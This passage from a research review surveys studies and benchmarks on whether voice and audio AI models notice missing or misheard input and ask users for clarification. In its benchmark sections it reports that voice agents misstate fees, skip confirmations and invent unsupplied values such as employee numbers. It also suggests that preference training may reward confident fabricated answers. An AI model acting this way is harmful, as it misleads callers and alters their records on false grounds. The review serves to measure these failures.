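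Training a model to admit a lack of skill might not help it flag a missing word, and could even make it less likely to do so. Ma and colleagues kept the original answer as the target whenever the model got a question right five times, whether or not it had needed the recording. As with He and colleagues' training set, this can reward answers based on the text alone, which a model is likely to give when noise hides the evidence. A model trained this way also learns to give a generic refusal. Ma and colleagues leave explaining the refusal and asking the user for more information to future work.

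Training a model to flag missing input would require recordings with different content, such as an intact clip paired with its answer and a masked copy paired with a reply that identifies the gap. It would also require clips with harmless noise, so that the model doesn't learn to decline whenever it hears static. Researchers would then have to check how often the model wrongly declines intact clips. Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, since Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about sound nearly doubled when Chen and colleagues retrained it on swapped soundtracks, but it also stopped declining silent clips.

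In 2025, Kuan and Lee trained audio models on synthesized negative samples, which are meant to teach a model what a recording does not contain. Nesterenko and colleagues group this method with BALSa-MA, which came from Kuan and Lee's related work on synthetic training data.

BALSa-MA, which was trained on negative examples, had mixed results in *AQUA-Bench*. With ordinary prompts, it was better than Qwen2.5-Omni on all four sets of audio at rejecting questions whose correct option was absent, but slightly worse on all four when the evidence itself was missing. It was also less accurate on three of the four sets of answerable questions, scoring 40.6% on musical instruments against Qwen2.5-Omni's 83.1%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of these differences the training caused.

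## Evidence from spoken requests, voice agents and users

The words a voice assistant misses are usually the user's own, so it can ask the user to repeat them. But each question takes the user's time, and the assistant may mishear the reply too.

### What a second turn recovers

Peng and colleagues took a speech recogniser and, without changing it, added small detectors that mark words it probably got wrong or skipped. GPT-5.2 then asks the user about those words, for up to three rounds. Another GPT-5.2 simulated the users, writing replies based on what the speaker had meant to say. A text-to-speech system spoke these replies.

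The researchers compared this with a method that asks nothing, in which GPT-5.2 corrects the transcript using the recogniser's best few guesses. The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken:

| Speech | Original transcript | Corrected without asking | Corrected after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| News read aloud | 4.23 | 3.78 | 3.77 |
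| Indian-accented English | 6.08 | 5.84 | 4.72 |
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.57 | 17.08 | 12.12 |

For clearly read news, asking the speaker was no better than correcting from context. For noisy calls, correcting from context fixed almost nothing, while asking removed 31% of the errors. Peng and colleagues explain that the right words didn't appear in any of the recogniser's guesses, so only the speaker could supply them. Likewise, only the speaker can supply a word masked by noise.

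Mishearing the replies reduced the benefit of asking. When GPT-5.2 received the simulated user's replies as text, asking removed more than 45% of the errors in noisy calls. When the replies were spoken and transcribed instead, asking removed nearly a third fewer errors. In one failure, the speaker said "We were dunzo" and then spelled out D-U-N-Z-O, but the system wrote "Zoe".

Real callers would probably lose more, because the simulated replies came in a clean voice with no accent. When the researchers used clones of the Indian-accented speakers' voices, which kept only part of the accent, the final error rate was 5.15% instead of 4.72%, a loss of about a third of the gain.

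Asking can also introduce errors into a correct transcript. Even with text replies, asking made the transcript worse for about 5.5% of samples from a collection of podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos, compared with at most 1.2% of samples for the news and accented speech.

Detecting the errors was a bigger obstacle. In noisy speech, the detector for misheard words caught 54% of them and wrongly marked 9.4% of the correct words. If one word in ten is wrong, every hundred words would get about five useful marks and eight false ones. A separate detector for skipped words caught 63% of them when part of the recording was silent, but only 22% when the recording was noisy. Between 304 and 322 of the 1,148 noisy utterances with errors received no marks, depending on how the system labelled errors, so the system never asked the user about them.

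A model judge rated about 60% of 141 clarification rounds natural and about 60% effective. The worst questions mostly concerned skipped words, which the system has to ask about even though they aren't in its transcript.

Asking for clarification nevertheless improved the assistant's answers. On two sets of 100 spoken instructions, distortion lowered the average quality score to 75.3 and 69.1 out of 100. Clarification raised the scores to 82.7 and 82.5, compared with 86.7 and 84.5 when the assistant received a perfect transcript. The recogniser was the same throughout, which shows that a developer can add flagging to a system without first improving its speech recognition.

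### When a question is worth the interruption

Parashar and colleagues designed their system, PARDON, to ask for a repetition while the person is still speaking. They trained it on pairs of recordings of the same speech, one from a distant microphone and one from a microphone worn by the speaker. A clearer repetition should help if the recogniser gets a word wrong only in the distant recording, but it probably won't if the recogniser makes the same mistake in both, perhaps because two words sound alike.

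For each piece of a word, PARDON estimates the number of errors that a repetition would fix:

*m* = *e*[(1 − *d*) + *dℓ*].

Here *e* is the probability of an error that a repetition would fix, *d* is the probability that such an error consists of skipped words, and *ℓ* is the number of words skipped. If *e* = 0.6, *d* = 0.5 and *ℓ* = 4, a repetition should fix 0.6 × (0.5 + 2) = 1.5 errors.

The system then subtracts a penalty for each word the speaker would have to repeat. It interrupts only if the remaining gain across a stretch of words is at least as large as a fixed penalty for interrupting. Suppose three words in a row have *m* values of 0.9, 1.5 and 0.8, and the penalty for repeating a word is 0.5. The net gain is 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.7, so PARDON asks if the penalty for interrupting is no more than 1.7. The repair score *R* in the masking experiment does not penalize questions.

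Parashar and colleagues tested PARDON on two collections of meetings and two of dinner parties. At a threshold where 70% of its marks were correct, PARDON found 33% and 39% of the errors in the two meeting collections, and 49% and 10% in the two dinner-party collections.

The researchers simulated the replies with either synthesized speech or the speaker's own words from the worn microphone. In one of the meeting collections, where the recogniser's word error rate was 30%, synthesized replies removed 23% of the errors and the speaker's own words removed 16%. They suggest that the worn microphone also picked up hesitations and other people's voices. In one of the dinner party collections, synthesized replies reduced the error rate from 64% to about 53%, so the transcript was still very poor.

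These gains required many questions. The researchers measured the burden on the speaker as

*B* = (interruptions per minute) + 0.05 × (repeated words per minute).

The meeting results came with a burden of about 6, or roughly five interruptions per minute of speech. In the conversations that Dingemanse and colleagues studied, people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Someone who had to repeat something every 12 seconds would probably move closer to the microphone or give up. A method that corrected the transcript without asking removed 6% of the errors in the meetings, and a burden of about 2 was enough to match it.

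One question can still reverse the meaning of a transcribed sentence. In a meeting about the design of a remote control, the recogniser wrote "We have the number buttons, I guess." PARDON asked what came before "the number", and the reply was "Leave out". The formula counts every wrong word equally, so this error has no more weight than a wrong "um". An assistant that acts on requests would need to weight words by how much they change the action.

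The published examples also include needless questions and failed repairs. In one, the speaker had to repeat "All these changes are not really", which the recogniser had already transcribed correctly. In another, the recogniser mistranscribed the repetition and the transcript stayed wrong. In a third, it transcribed the reply correctly, including the missing words "subtitles" and "buttons", but the language model that edits the transcript left them out. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't say how common each kind is.

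The recordings were of real meetings and dinners, but nobody was actually interrupted. If speakers were stopped mid-sentence and asked what they had said between two particular words, they might not remember or might put it differently. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the repair harder.

### Voice agents that change records

Mishearing can do more harm when an assistant acts on what it heard. *EVA-Bench* tests 12 voice agents on 213 simulated phone calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's HR department and an IT help desk. A simulated caller speaks to each agent, and each scenario runs five times. The agent completes a task only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state, so one wrong character in a booking code can make it fail.

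Clarification counts towards two other scores. The faithfulness score is the lowest of five ratings. One penalises acting on ambiguous or contradictory input without asking, and another penalises using a value nobody supplied, such as an invented employee number. The conversation-progression score penalises failing to ask about ambiguous input, but also penalises vague questions and asking again for information the caller has already given.

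The main results don't separate clarification from the other behaviour in these scores, so they give only indirect evidence of whether clarification rises with task success. Across the 12 agents, the rank correlation between task completion and faithfulness is 0.17, far below the roughly 0.59 needed for significance at the 5% level. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed the most tasks, 73.9%, but its average faithfulness was only 0.36 out of 1. A cascade built on GPT-5.4 completed 60.9% and had the highest faithfulness, 0.75.

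Task completion was more closely related to conversation progression. Among the nine cascade and hybrid agents (a hybrid takes in audio directly but uses a separate system to speak), the rank correlation was 0.58. This is below the roughly 0.7 needed for significance with nine agents, but compatible with a fairly strong relationship.

Agents could mislead the caller even when they completed the task. Across all 12 agents, the judge found at least one clear faithfulness failure with material consequences in 43.5% of calls. These failures include misstated fees and skipped confirmations as well as failures to clarify.

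The results for names and codes suggest that agents often failed to use the second turn well. Across the seven cascades, the recogniser's accuracy in transcribing these details had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of tasks the agent completed. If agents had reliably noticed doubtful codes and obtained corrections, a weak recogniser would have made calls longer but had less effect on whether they succeeded. With only seven systems, other differences between them could also have contributed to the correlation.

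A French accent combined with café noise lowered the cascades' task completion by an average of 19 points, even though they could have asked the caller to repeat things. The average for the three end-to-end agents fell by less than 5 points, possibly because they heard the details better rather than because they asked more questions.

Some agents stopped responding after a caller answered a question. In one cascade, 395 of the 1,065 calls ended because the agent went silent. In five of the seven cascades, more than half of these silences followed a caller's turn of fewer than five words, often a confirmation such as "Yes, that's correct." Others followed a spelled-out code. Clarifying questions tend to produce such replies, so an agent could ask the right question and then fail to respond to the answer.

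*EVA-Bench* does not test how a voice agent responds when the caller leaves out information the agent needs. If the simulated caller does this, or garbles a code, the program discards the call and runs it again. This keeps the caller's mistakes from lowering the agent's score, but the remaining calls mostly test whether the agent recovers from its own mishearing.

### Unclear goals and insufficient evidence

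*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests that are incomplete even when the model hears every word. Its benchmark, O-IN-Bench, has 1,000 computer-generated videos in Chinese and English in which people speak to an assistant or to one another. The model sees and hears the whole video, then gives one written reply or stays silent.

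In one group of videos, the user's goal is unclear, which excludes requests that merely allow several good solutions. In another group, the question is whether there is enough evidence to answer. A reply earns half credit if it is in the user's language and takes the right form, such as a clarifying question or a qualified conclusion, and full credit if its content is also right.

The researchers tested 30 model configurations, including several from the second half of 2026. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

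| Model | Direct requests | Unclear goal | Sufficiency of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.0 | 47.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6 | 53.0 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 70.3 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.9 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.6 | 61.0 | 39.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 65.5 | 43.9 | 33.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 57.4 | 50.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 51.4 | 26.2 | 38.0 |
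| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.9 | 29.3 | 30.4 |

No model scored above 44.6 when it had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, although the best score on direct requests was 75.0. The full results also allow rank correlations between the score on direct requests and the other two scores:

| Models | Unclear goal | Sufficiency of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| The 20 that scored above 50 on direct requests | 0.57 | −0.05 |

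The correlations for unclear goals are the best evidence from spoken requests that more capable models are better at asking for missing information. The 0.86 correlation is partly due to very weak models that failed at nearly everything, for instance by describing the scene instead of replying. But the correlation remains significant among the 20 stronger models.

The relationship disappears for insufficient evidence among those 20, as it did among the stronger models in *AQUA-Bench*. The scores imply that the insufficient-evidence group contains only about 46 videos, so chance could hide a modest relationship. The difference may also arise because a model can often tell from the request and the situation that a goal is unclear, but it can judge the evidence only by checking a clear request against what it saw and heard.

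Xin and colleagues also made 147 pairs of videos in which the same request needs different replies because one detail of the scene has changed. The five best models got both videos in a pair fully right 19.5% of the time, close to the 19.0% expected if success on one video had no bearing on success on the other. So a model that handled a request correctly in one video was hardly more likely to handle it correctly in the other. Only some of the pairs concern missing information, but the result is a reason for caution about inferring one behaviour from another.

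Adding the user's request as text improved the scores of 27 of the 30 configurations. The weakest models gained the most, and the strongest changed little. Weaker models may therefore score higher on tests that pair a recording with a written question than they would with spoken requests.

Models also replied when nobody was speaking to them. In some pairs of videos, the speaker addresses the assistant in one video and another person in the other. The five best models made the same decision about whether to reply for both videos in 71% of these pairs. An assistant that makes this error could interrupt a private conversation to ask for a missing detail. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the highest score for unclear goals, made this error in only 28% of the pairs, so asking good questions needn't mean interrupting more.

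### What user preferences measure

A voice assistant's benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how users judge it. *Mind the Gap!*, a 2025 ACL conference study, collected 7,500 interactions between audio models and 484 participants and compared the participants' preferences with the models' scores on existing benchmarks. No single benchmark had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.33 with user preference. Without ties, a tau of 0.33 means that benchmark scores and user preferences put two models in the same order about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Together, the benchmarks explained 30% of the variation in preference.

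These results support the general claim that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how people experience a voice model. They don't show that accurate models fail to flag missing information, because people's preferences also reflect qualities like tone, length and speed.

User preferences can even reward fabrication. Users know what they said, so they will often notice a misheard name and may rate the assistant lower for it. But when they ask for a fact they don't know, a confident made-up answer can sound better than an admission that something is missing. Users notice over-refusal more easily because they can tell that their question was clear. Training on preferences alone could therefore reduce needless questions while leaving some fabricated answers in place.

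### From recordings to conversations

The recording-based tests probably exaggerate the harm from some guesses about a user's own words. If noise hides the day in "Move the meeting to Thursday" and the assistant replies, "I've moved it to Tuesday," the user can correct the mistake, whereas a reply of "Done" would give them no reason to check. Reading back what it heard would protect the user even when the assistant can't tell that it is guessing. This is less useful for irreversible actions, unless the assistant does it before acting, and it doesn't help when the missing fact comes from someone else's recording.

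In other ways, those tests overstate how well an assistant would perform, because it must also understand the user's reply and use it correctly. If a model flags half of all lost words and repairs two-thirds of those, it recovers only a third of all lost words.

The successful repairs by Peng and colleagues and by Parashar and colleagues relied on detectors trained to find errors and a fixed procedure for asking about them. Huang and colleagues tested audio models without any such help, so the low flagging rates in the masking experiment don't contradict those repairs. Testing the same models on masked recordings and in live calls with real people would show how closely their behaviour in the two settings is related, if the researchers also counted needless questions.
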